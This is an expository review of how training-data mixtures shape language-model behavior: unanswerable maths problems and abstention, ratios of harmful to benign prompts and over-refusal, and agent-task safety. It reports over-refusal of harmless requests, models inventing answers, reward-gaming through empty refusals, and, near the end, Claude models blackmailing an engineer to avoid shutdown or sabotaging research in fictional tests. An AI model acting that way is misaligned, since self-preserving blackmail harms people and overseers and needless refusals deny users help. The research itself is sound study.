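Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before PPO training on ordinary competition mathematics and on 8% afterward. The rate fell even though every question ended with an instruction to put "I don't know" in the answer box if the model did not know the answer. Shi and colleagues call this loss a hallucination tax, because the model invents an answer instead of abstaining.

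They counted only that exact phrase in the box, so a model that objected in other words got no credit. A broader measure gives a less clear result. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored responses to unanswerable problems, giving the most credit for asking for the missing fact, some for a plain "I don't know", and a penalty for an invented answer. Ordinary PPO lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the same kind of word problem from 33.5 to 8.8, but slightly raised a simpler score that measured only abstention, from 72.6 to 74.1.

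### Making a problem unanswerable

Shi and colleagues started with about 40,000 competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini alter them in one of five ways:

- Delete a condition that the solution needs.
- Make a condition vague, for example by changing "20 white pebbles" to "more than 20".
- Add an impossible condition, such as a machine that produces 30 cans every 0 minutes.
- Ask about something the problem never mentions, such as the marbles of a person who has none.
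- Remove the question itself.

The model chose the method and could decline if no plausible change existed. Its instructions also prohibited words such as "unspecified" that would reveal the change.

In one of the original problems, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The rest average 35 7/17. The numbers must run from 1 to 69, and the erased one is 7. The altered version leaves out "starting with 1", so the numbers could run from 27 to 44 with 37 erased, or from 18 to 52 with 21 erased. After ordinary training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After training with altered problems, it found that many combinations would fit and answered "I don't know".

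Shi and colleagues trained four models with 0, 1, 10, 30 or 50% of the training problems replaced by altered versions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem or for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for everything else.

### Results with one problem in ten altered

The table compares ordinary training with training on the 10% mixture. The first three score columns show how often the model abstained on unanswerable questions, and the last shows its accuracy on GSM8K, where every problem has an answer.

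| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Altered competition problems | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's error rate on GSM8K rose by half, from 10% to 15%, although Shi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal. The model's accuracy stayed at 72% on MATH-500 and fell from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems. Tong and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they applied this recipe to Qwen3-8B. Accuracy was about six points lower than after ordinary PPO on GSM8K, but only one point lower on MATH-500.

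### The effect of the ratio

A simple calculation shows why a larger share of unanswerable problems can reduce accuracy. Suppose that a share u of the problems are unanswerable and the model cannot tell which. On a problem that it would solve with probability p if an answer existed, "I don't know" earns u on average and an attempt earns (1 − u)p. Abstaining therefore pays more when

p < u / (1 − u).

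The table gives this threshold for each ratio, along with the approximate abstention rates of two models, averaged over the three unanswerable test sets.

| Share of unanswerable problems | Blind abstention pays if p is below | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | under 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 11% | 80% | 15% |
| 30% | 43% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 95% | 95% |

When half of the training problems are unanswerable, a model that could not tell them from answerable ones would earn at least as much reward on average by abstaining as by answering. The models could partly tell them apart, so they kept answering most of the problems they could solve. As the share of unanswerable problems rose from 0% to 50%, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53% at every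 ratio.

Tong and colleagues found the same trade-off with their own altered problems and a reward that favored asking for the missing fact. As the share of these problems rose from 10% to 30% to 50%, the score for handling them rose from 28.3 to 43.8 to 53.2, while GSM8K accuracy fell from 92.5% to 90.1% to 82.1%.

A developer can also penalize abstention on answerable problems. A penalty of c lowers the threshold by c, so with 30% unanswerable problems, a penalty of 0.5 removes the incentive to abstain blindly. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) tested such a penalty on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They first fine-tuned the model on examples of abstention, then ran GRPO on Shi and colleagues' dataset, with about 30% of the problems unanswerable. Without a penalty, the model abstained on 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also on 36.2% of answerable ones. A penalty of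 1 reduced these rates to 68.1% and 20.4% and raised accuracy on answerable questions from 46.1% to 57.2%. When they left out the unanswerable training questions, accuracy reached 67.5%, but the model abstained on only 4.4% of unanswerable questions.

### Rewarding abstention without unanswerable problems

Abstaining can also earn more reward than answering on ordinary problems if wrong answers are penalized. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. An attempt with probability p of being correct then earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so abstaining earns more when λ exceeds p/(1 − p). Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was right in 70% of its attempts at GSM8K problems, so the threshold was about 2.3.

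With a penalty of about 9, the model stopped answering almost entirely in both runs. With a penalty of about 3, slightly above the threshold, it kept answering in the only run at that setting. Bottman and Oblomkov explain such cases by noting that training can raise the pass rate, and with it the threshold, before the model learns to abstain. A penalty that suits a model at the start of training may therefore be too weak later. This method teaches a model to avoid problems it often gets wrong, which is different from noticing that a problem lacks a necessary fact.

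### The model that barely learned

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned to abstain only when at least 30% of the problems were unanswerable. A likely reason is that it almost never wrote "I don't know", so it was rarely rewarded for abstaining. Each run produced about 205,000 rollouts, of which about 20,000 were attempts at unanswerable problems in the 10% mixture. If the model wrote "I don't know" once in 10,000 of these attempts, it would have been rewarded for abstaining about twice, compared with about ten times in the 50% mixture. Shi and colleagues do not report how often the model wrote the phrase, so this explanation is untested.

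*Mem-π* (2026) studies an analogous case, a model that either generates a memory for an agent or abstains with a special token. When the model initially chose each option about half the time, its abstention rate settled within about 100 steps. When it almost never abstained at first, the rate rose slowly to about 21% and never reached the level of the first run.

### What the models learned to recognize

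Shi and colleagues argue that their models learned to reason about uncertainty and the limits of their own knowledge. Their main evidence is that the models abstained more often on factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, even though the altered problems in training were all mathematical. But they tested only the unanswerable questions from a collection that also contains 2,337 answerable ones, so a model that abstained on nearly every question outside mathematics would have achieved the same 99%.

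Liang and colleagues tested both kinds of question. The table shows how their full training changed abstention in five of the eight subjects.

| Subject | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Abstention on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.4% → 68.6% | 4.5% → 0.4% |
| Fact-checking | 12.0% → 73.0% | 47.0% → 50.0% |
| Medicine | 0% → 53.0% | 5.0% → 11.0% |
| World knowledge | 20.5% → 58.5% | 21.5% → 39.0% |
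| Ethics | 8.0% → 31.0% | 0% → 8.0% |

The model became more selective in mathematics, the subject of its reinforcement learning. In five of the other seven subjects, it also abstained more on answerable questions, especially in world knowledge. It did so less often than before in biology and on questions about social bias. The supervised examples covered these other subjects too, so the gains do not come from mathematics alone. *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on questions accompanied by retrieved documents. It tested three models fine-tuned to abstain, including Abstain-R1, and each abstained more often where it should but attempted fewer answerable questions.

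Models may also learn to abstain on a whole type of question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 750 factual questions, with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a rejected answer. The training set included twelve questions about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the model answered correctly. When the grader accepted all twelve answers, the trained model refused to name 5% of the other former capitals it had known. When the grader rejected them, it refused to name 90%, although it still abstained on only 6–8% of questions overall. The model had not forgotten the capitals, since in similar runs with strict AI judges, blocking the words "I don't know" produced the right answer in about 95% of the refused cases.

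This matters because some of the altered mathematics problems were faulty. Two of the authors checked a random sample and judged 86.9% of o3-mini's changes correct, leaving about 13% faulty. They agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52), so the true rate is uncertain. In the 10% mixture, about 1.3% of all training problems would be faulty, which is close to the twelve questions in 750, or 1.6%, that determined how the model treated the former capitals. If the faulty problems were still solvable and shared a recognizable feature, the model could learn to abstain on a type of problem it can solve.

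Training on unanswerable questions may also make a model more likely to abstain when its reasoning identifies missing information. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The model's reasoning identified missing information in 45.3% of unanswerable questions, but the model abstained on only 18.6%. After GRPO with a reward for abstaining on such questions, identification rose to 64.7% and abstention to 52.7%. The gap between the two shrank from about 27 points to 12.

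Yue and Vance found that even accurate rewards added little to the model's knowledge of which new questions to avoid. For comparison, they sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained model and made it abstain where the answers disagreed most. At the same abstention rate, models trained with the correct answers were no better than this rule at choosing which questions to skip. The main benefit of training was that the model needed only one answer per question instead of 32.

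### Removing the instruction

These results don't show whether a model would abstain without being invited to. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which reused the altered problems for a quarter of its mathematics questions. Their full method raised Qwen3-4B's abstention rate on altered competition problems from 5.5% to as much as 78.1%. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues put an instruction to say "I don't know" in half of the training prompts. When they removed it from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

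The result is surprising because half of the training prompts also lacked the instruction. The sampling problem may explain it. If the model wrote "I don't know" only when told that it could, it never abstained on the prompts without the instruction, so there was no abstention to reward. It would then have learned to abstain with the instruction and answer without it, much as an inoculation prompt ties a behavior to its wording. Supervised examples of abstention without the instruction might break this link, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

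In their brief account, they don't name the model or explain how they scored answers that pointed out the missing information without using the expected phrase. A strict scoring rule could make the failure look more complete than it was. Still, the result means that the 85% and 99% in Shi and colleagues' experiments apply to prompts that offer abstention as an option, which users' ordinary questions seldom do.

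Later work has not settled the point. Liang and colleagues still instructed the model in the test prompt to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, so their results on new subjects do not show what happens without that instruction. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a model trained with an instruction to output "unknown" if the documents did not contain the answer. The researchers omitted the instruction from the test prompt because they wanted an answer to every question, but they did not use this change to measure whether the model still output "unknown".

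An instruction alone can also make a model abstain about as often as training does. Gu and colleagues told the untrained DeepSeek model to check first whether it had all the necessary information. It abstained on 52.7% of unanswerable questions, the same rate as after GRPO. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the rate was 65.8% with the instruction and 63.6% after GRPO. Comparing a trained model with an instruction to an untrained model without one would therefore exaggerate the effect of training.

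Behavior learned in reinforcement learning does not always depend on the instruction used in training. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes an agent that learned, under a long prompt, to complete tasks without using more access than it needed. With a one-line prompt, its rate of safe success barely changed, from 97.6% to 97.4%. But the untrained agent already reached 58.0% with the short prompt, so the behavior had never depended much on the instruction. Saying "I don't know" may be harder to carry over because many models rarely say it unprompted.

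Wang and colleagues advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt, where it accompanies every question. Developers can instead use a filter outside the model to withhold answers, which requires no such instruction. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models only for accuracy and withheld answers when a separate confidence estimate was low. At the same abstention rate, the error rate among the remaining answers was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, a method that rewards abstention during reinforcement learning. Developers can also adjust the filter's threshold after training, whereas even retraining with different rewards barely changed TruthRL's abstention rate. These tests used factual questions that had answers, so they don't show whether such a filter would catch a mathematics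 problem with a missing condition.

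## The ratio of harmful to benign requests

As with unanswerable questions, a prompt set needs enough harmful requests for the model to earn rewards for refusing, but not so many that refusing everything earns nearly the full reward. Developers therefore mix harmful and harmless requests, and the ratio affects how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

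*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), an early example from Anthropic, used roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign requests for reinforcement learning. The training set had 673,973 red-team prompts, which aim to draw harmful behavior out of a model, and 609,596 ordinary requests for help, so red-team prompts made up about 53%. People wrote 42,496 of the red-team prompts and 135,296 of the ordinary requests, and a language model wrote the rest. Of the machine-written prompts, 491,142 red-team prompts and all 474,300 ordinary requests were added for the reinforcement learning stage.

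They used this set in every reinforcement learning run, so their results don't show the effect of the ratio, but they do show how much the policy's behavior depends on the reward. When the reward model was trained only on judgments of helpfulness, the policy became more harmful during training, although more than half of its prompts were red-team prompts. When the reward model was also trained on crowdworkers' judgments of harmlessness, the policy became evasive and gave canned replies to sensitive questions, because the crowdworkers had favored such replies.

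Another AI judged the harmlessness of the constitutional models' answers using 16 written principles. These models were almost never evasive and usually explained their objections. This may not be due to the reward alone, since the models had first learned to imitate answers that engaged with sensitive topics. With too much training, the models became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

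### OpenAI's changes to the mixture

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, varied the mixture directly. OpenAI's researchers combined ordinary prompts with a safety set of about 6,700 conversations, which called for three kinds of response:

- **Hard refusal:** a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, with nothing added. This applied to requests such as one for a malware program.
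- **Soft refusal:** a reply that acknowledges the user's distress, gently encourages them to seek help and declines to describe methods of self-harm.
- **Compliance:** a normal, helpful answer. These prompts included cases close to the boundary, such as a request to classify a hateful text or summarize a historical event.

The training set contained 5,871 of the conversations, and the test set contained 880. Human labelers marked 2,679 of the training prompts for hard refusal, 2,679 for compliance and 513 for soft refusal.

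The reward had two parts:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The helpfulness score came from an ordinary reward model. Each φ was a number based on another language model's judgment of the answer, such as the probability that it contained an apology, judgmental language or forbidden content. Mu and colleagues used about 20 such numbers for each kind of response. They chose the weights w so that ideal answers would score higher than flawed ones on a set of machine-written examples.

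Mu and colleagues then changed the mixture in three ways, keeping the rest of the training fixed. For these runs, they started from a model trained with about 0.5% of the computing power used for their largest model, which was comparable in size to GPT-4. They report the direction of each effect but not exact figures.

| Change to the prompts | Safety | Over-refusal | Style of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
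| More safety prompts of all kinds | Better | Slightly worse | Improved most |
| More hard-refusal prompts per compliance prompt | Better | Worse | Not described |
| More self-harm prompts | Not harmed | Not harmed | Better soft refusals |

The second change produced a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. The third change raised the number of self-harm prompts from about a quarter of the number of compliance prompts to about the same number, without producing a clear trade-off. This is probably because the model was learning how to refuse, which doesn't conflict with answering harmless requests. A single ratio of harmful to harmless prompts would hide this distinction because it counts hard and soft refusals together.

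### The same prompts with a different reward

Mu and colleagues also compared rewards on their largest model. Members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which model had written each one. The table gives the results.

| Safety reward | Safety prompts in training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 93.6% | 98.1% |
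| Reward model trained on human ratings | Yes | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based reward | Yes | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The last two models trained on the same prompts, but one refused 15.3% of harmless requests and the other only 3.0%. The first refused a request for the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball, which the second answered.

Besides the reward, the two models differed in the worked answers they had learned from before reinforcement learning. Two comparisons on the smaller model avoid this problem. When Mu and colleagues added the rule-based score to the reward model trained on human ratings, over-refusal fell by 16 percentage points. When they kept the safety prompts but rewarded only helpfulness, none of the answers to hard-refusal prompts had the ideal style, compared with 76.7% with the rule-based score. The safety prompts alone were therefore not enough to teach that style.

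The balance of the reward model's training data also mattered. In an earlier run with human ratings, the policy refused every harmless request in the test set. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but it contained three times as many high-rated refusals as low-rated ones. Only a third of the harmless prompts included a refusal that deserved a low rating. The reward model had therefore learned to score unnecessary refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. After Mu and colleagues added a low-rated refusal to every harmless prompt, the policy no longer refused everything. Balancing the policy's prompts would not have fixed this, because the reward itself was wrong.

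### Training a reasoning model on harmful requests alone

A model that reasons before it answers can also lose its reasoning if its training prompts are too one-sided. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) introduced a training method called TARS in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* and tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They first fine-tuned the model on about 3,600 examples of DeepSeek-R1 reasoning about harmful requests, then trained it with GRPO.

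On harmful prompts, a separate model rated the final answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as violence and harassment. If the highest rating was below 0.1, the answer earned a reward of 1. Otherwise, it earned 1 minus the highest rating. An apology, an unrelated remark or a blank answer could each earn the full reward.

When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon approached its maximum and the responses became much shorter. The model also began to refuse harmless requests. Once all the responses in each group received the same reward, the reward could no longer correct this.

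They therefore added harmless prompts and used a different reward model to score how helpful the answers were. Some of these prompts were ordinary instructions, and others were borderline, meaning they sounded harmful but were not. They tried sets of 2,000 prompts in which 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% were harmful. As the harmful share rose, the model gave fewer harmful answers, refused more harmless requests and reasoned for less time.

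The share of harmful prompts mattered much less with other training methods. Kim and colleagues used the same prompts for supervised fine-tuning and for direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed collection of better and worse answers. With either method, the model's safety changed little between 10% and 90% harmful prompts. Reinforcement learning also gave a better trade-off between safety and over-refusal, and letting the model reason improved that trade-off further.

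Kim and colleagues ran two further tests that separated the effects of the prompts and the reward. In one, they scored the helpfulness of answers to harmful prompts instead of adding harmless prompts. The trade-off between safety and refusals was about as good, but mixing the prompts let them choose from a wider range of rates for both. In the other, they left out the borderline prompts, and the resulting models refused more harmless requests without becoming safer.

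### One reward for the reasoning and another for the answer

In a later experiment, Kim and Kumar (2026) kept the ratio fixed and changed the reward (*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*). They started from the same partly trained 1.5-billion-parameter model and used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Of the harmless prompts, 10% were borderline.

On harmful prompts, the researchers rewarded the model both for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and for giving a safe final answer. They expected this exploration to help the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They compared the results using a score from 0 to 1, the quadratic mean of the rate of safe responses to harmful prompts and the rate of compliance with harmless ones.

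| Reward on harmful prompts | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Safe answer only | 0.892 |
| Both rewards added together and applied to the whole response | 0.910 |
| Each reward applied to its own part of the response | 0.930 |

The models had the same starting point and trained on the same prompts, so the ratio of harmful to benign requests can't explain the differences between them. Kim and Kumar averaged the weights of four runs to produce each model, so these scores don't show how much individual runs vary.

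The reward on harmful prompts also affected behavior on harmless ones. Adding the two rewards together without limiting which rollouts updated the model increased harmful reasoning on ordinary instructions as well, and made the answers less helpful. This is another example of interference between prompts through shared weights, here with the ratio of harmful to benign prompts held constant.

### Five harmful requests for each harmless one

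Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger model trained with a very different ratio. Beam has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active at a time. Reflection AI trained a separate version for safety and alignment, then used distillation to combine it with a version trained mainly on coding, reasoning and agent tasks.

Safety tasks made up 5% of the prompt mixture for the safety and alignment version, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. The safety tasks included single questions, longer conversations and tasks with tools. An AI judge passed responses that answered harmless requests, and responses that refused harmful ones or redirected the conversation.

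During reinforcement learning, the refusal rate on harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. Distillation then lowered the refusal rate by 4.4% and raised compliance by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the stage before, the two stages together raised refusal of harmful requests by about 3.5% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by about 1.6%.

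The final model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. In earlier versions, Reflection AI also saw reinforcement learning increase refusal and distillation partly reverse the change. It reports no comparison with other ratios, so the loss of compliance during reinforcement learning may have had causes other than the large share of harmful tasks.

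### Why the ratios are not comparable

The five recipes define their ratios over different sets of prompts.

| Recipe | Harmful to harmless | Harmless prompts included in the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 1.1 to 1 | Ordinary requests for help |
| Rule-based rewards | 1.2 to 1 | Ordinary requests and cases near the boundary |
| TARS | From 1 to 9 up to 9 to 1 | Ordinary and borderline requests, from sources of equal size |
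| Competing rewards | 1 to 1 | 90% ordinary and 10% borderline |
| Beam | 5 to 1 | Harmless tasks within the safety set |

Beam's ratio covers only the safety prompts, which made up 5% of its training mixture. If the other tasks contained no harmful requests, such requests made up about 4.2% of all Beam's prompts, compared with 53% in Constitutional AI. OpenAI's ratio also leaves out the ordinary prompts outside its safety set.

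Even a ratio over the whole prompt set would be a poor guide, because most harmless prompts don't help the model learn where the boundary is. The incentive works as it does for unanswerable questions and depends on h, the share of harmful prompts among those that the model can't tell apart. Let refusing a harmful request earn 1 and answering it 0, while answering a harmless request earns a on average and refusing it earns r. Refusing all of these prompts then pays more than answering them when

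h / (1 − h) > a − r.

If a is 1 and r is 0, refusing earns more reward on average than answering when more than half of these prompts are harmful. If a − r is 0.5, the threshold falls to a third. The scale of the reward can therefore change the effect of a given ratio. This matters less with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and so can give a small difference in reward as much weight as a large one.

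The calculation includes only prompts that the model confuses with one another. Adding many questions about the mood of a poem barely changes h, because the model is unlikely to mistake them for harmful requests. In a set like Kim and Kumar's, 1,000 harmful prompts would come with 1,000 harmless ones, but only 100 of those would be borderline. If the model confused all the harmful prompts with the borderline ones, the relevant ratio would be 10 to 1. If half the harmless prompts were borderline, as in the sources for TARS, it would be 2 to 1. These are extreme cases, since many harmful requests are easy to recognize.

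The ratio is also a poor guide to how many prompts provide a training signal. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, sampled 64 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 5,000 disguised harmful requests. On 2,607 of these, the model never gave a harmful answer. If the reward measured only safety, all the answers to each of those requests would earn the same reward at the start of reinforcement learning, and the model would learn nothing from them. A set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts could therefore start with a useful signal from less than half of its harmful prompts. Before reinforcement learning, Reflection AI removed tasks that Beam could already handle reliably. A ratio measured after such filtering covers only the remaining tasks, so it isn't directly comparable to one measured before.

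The effect of a given mixture can also depend on model size. In early tests, Reflection AI enlarged its safety model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or training method. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. The larger model was evidently better at recognizing harmless requests, so a ratio that makes a small model refuse too much may suit a larger one.

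### Why borderline requests teach more

A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless wording. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that safety training teaches models to associate this wording with refusal too. In one of their examples, the harmful request is how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office, and the harmless version is how to retrieve documents from the cabinet legally and securely. A model trained only to refuse the harmful request can learn to refuse questions about filing cabinets and office documents in general.

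A test of this used supervised fine-tuning on a Llama 3 model whose safety training another developer had largely removed. Before the fine-tuning, the model refused 3.6% of the harmless versions. After fine-tuning on harmful requests alone, it refused all the harmless versions. When the training also included benign examples, it refused 71% of the harmless versions, but only 45% of loose paraphrases that left out some of the original details. Refusal was less common when the wording was further from that of the harmful requests.

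To weaken the link, Xue and colleagues used the harmless versions as training prompts. They compared these matched prompts with a general collection of everyday instructions, including in a reinforcement learning run with PPO. The first three score columns below show refusal rates on harmless requests, and the last shows the compliance rate on harmful ones.

| Benign prompts used in PPO | Ordinary chat | Benign requests on sensitive topics | Difficult borderline requests | Compliance with harmful requests |
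|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 5.0% | 10% | 16.8% | 84.6% |
| General instructions | 6.7% | 67% | 98.5% | 0.3% |
| Matched to the harmful prompts | 4.4% | 18% | 57.1% | 9.7% |

With general instructions, the model still answered ordinary chat but refused almost every difficult borderline request. A developer who tested it only on everyday questions would have missed the problem. The matched prompts greatly reduced over-refusal but also made the model less safe. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they could have overlooked refusals worded differently.

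Ordinary requests would help less in reinforcement learning because a model that never refuses them, such as a question about a poem, produces no refusals for the reward to penalize. A borderline request produces refusals in some rollouts, and penalizing them weakens the link between refusal and the wording the request shares with its harmful version. Refusing the harmful version still earns a reward, so the model has to rely more on what makes that version harmful.

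Matched prompts helped even more in the supervised runs. The Llama 3 model refused 95.8% of GSM8K problems when trained with about 22,000 general instructions, but 1.0% when trained with only 248 matched prompts. In the reinforcement learning runs, it refused none of these problems with either kind of benign prompt, so general instructions seem to have protected ordinary tasks better there than in the supervised runs.

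When Xue and colleagues rewrote the matched prompts to be less similar to the harmful ones, the supervised model's refusal rate on ordinary chat rose from 21.1% to 54.6%. A second rewrite, with even less similar prompts, raised it to 60.3%. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 8.0% to 3.5% with the first rewrite and to 4.2% with the second. To reduce over-refusal, a harmless prompt therefore had to resemble the requests the model was learning to refuse.

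Gupta and colleagues found a similar effect with another method, also using only supervised fine-tuning. They kept harmful prompts that the model had sometimes, but not always, answered harmfully. For each prompt, they used one of the model's own safe answers as the training example. They trained on the half of these prompts that had produced harmful answers most often, either alone or alternating with an equal number of borderline prompts. In another run, they replaced that half with a random half.

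The table gives results for two Llama 3 models, with the 8-billion-parameter model first in each cell and the 3-billion-parameter model second.

| Training prompts | Compliance with disguised harmful requests | Refusal of borderline requests | Refusal of plain harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 11.5% / 20.1% | 22.4% / 14.3% | 4.5% / 5.1% |
| Hardest half alone | 2.1% / 1.1% | 83.8% / 90.0% | 32.0% / 55.1% |
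| Hardest half with borderline | 5.1% / 3.4% | 49.0% / 66.2% | 14.3% / 19.0% |
| Random half with borderline | 7.9% / 6.8% | 30.0% / 52.4% | 16.7% / 13.7% |

Adding borderline prompts reversed much of the over-refusal while increasing compliance with harmful requests by only two to three percentage points. Both models still refused borderline requests far more often than before training. The smaller model refused more of them than the larger one, which fits Reflection AI's finding that larger models do better.

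This result doesn't contradict the finding by Kim and colleagues that supervised fine-tuning barely responded to the ratio. Every set they compared contained at least 10% harmless prompts, whereas Gupta and colleagues compared a set with no benign prompts to one in which half the prompts were borderline. The two studies also used different example answers.

The difficulty of the harmful prompts mattered even at a fixed ratio. In the mixed sets, training on the hardest half of the harmful prompts made the models safer than training on a random half, but it also made them refuse more borderline requests. A developer who keeps only the hardest harmful prompts can therefore make a model refuse more without changing the ratio.

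Gupta and colleagues argue that borderline prompts work better than ordinary ones because they resemble disguised harmful requests, but they did not test a mixture with ordinary benign prompts. The direct evidence for this in reinforcement learning comes from the PPO runs by Xue and colleagues and the comparison by Kim and colleagues with and without borderline prompts. Both studies used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

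## Safety training on chat and behavior in agent tasks

The previous section mostly covered how models decide whether to help with a user's request. In an agent task, the model works through many steps with tools such as email or a file system, and it can do harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic tested for this in 2025 with fictional scenarios. In one of them, a model learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes tried to blackmail him, and models from other companies also took harmful actions in such scenarios.

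Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether Anthropic's safety training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, or whether training on other abilities had caused it as a side effect. They think it is more likely that the safety training didn't cover situations like these. The vast majority of the safety data for Claude 4 was ordinary chat without tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on its pre-training, treating the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acting as AI characters in such stories often do. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

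Their main evidence is that better safety data reduced the problem and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. This shows that safety data can fix the behavior, but the cause is less certain than they suggest. The reinforcement learning run they cite used only prompts aimed at harmlessness, so it couldn't show whether training on coding or other abilities had contributed.

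### Supervised training near the test and far from it

Most of the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which is faster to repeat. Kutasov and colleagues write that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning with a suitable reward, but they give no figures for this.

They began with training scenarios much like the tests. These scenarios, called honeypots, give the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. All the training in the table was supervised.

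| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, good behavior with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |

While answers were being sampled, the system prompt included an instruction meant to encourage ethical reasoning, for example to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty. The instruction was removed before training. The assistant behaved well in every example with or without it, but answers sampled with it more often explained why the unethical option was wrong.

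They also tried selecting examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for training on human preferences. This worked even less well than the 15% version, and they suspect the reward model also rated behavior inaccurately in these situations. Adding agent prompts to reinforcement learning would help little if a reward model like this scored the answers.

In the advice data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks the assistant what to do. The assistant only gives advice and has no tools. Yet training on this data reduced misbehavior in the agent tests by the same amount as training on 28 times as many tokens of honeypot data. Kutasov and colleagues give the resulting misbehavior rate as zero in their introduction, but their later comparisons imply about 1%. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated test of misbehavior.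 Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data.

These results complicate the explanation based on coverage, because the advice data is chat, like the earlier training that left the gap. The earlier data must have lacked something besides tools, possibly enough dilemmas in which breaking a rule would serve a legitimate goal. The prompts alone were not enough. Training on the advice data barely reduced misbehavior without a final preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have.

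Kutasov and colleagues also used supervised training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, neither of which contained prompts to answer. In one comparison, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The result supports their idea that a model's expectations from pre-training affect what it does in situations that safety training barely covers.

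### Tools the model never needs

Kutasov and colleagues varied the prompts used in reinforcement learning, starting with a supervised fine-tuned version of the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4. The ordinary prompts contained a harmful request or an attempt to get around the model's safety training, with a short system prompt or none. For some of the prompts, they added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these system prompts described a situation in which helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable.

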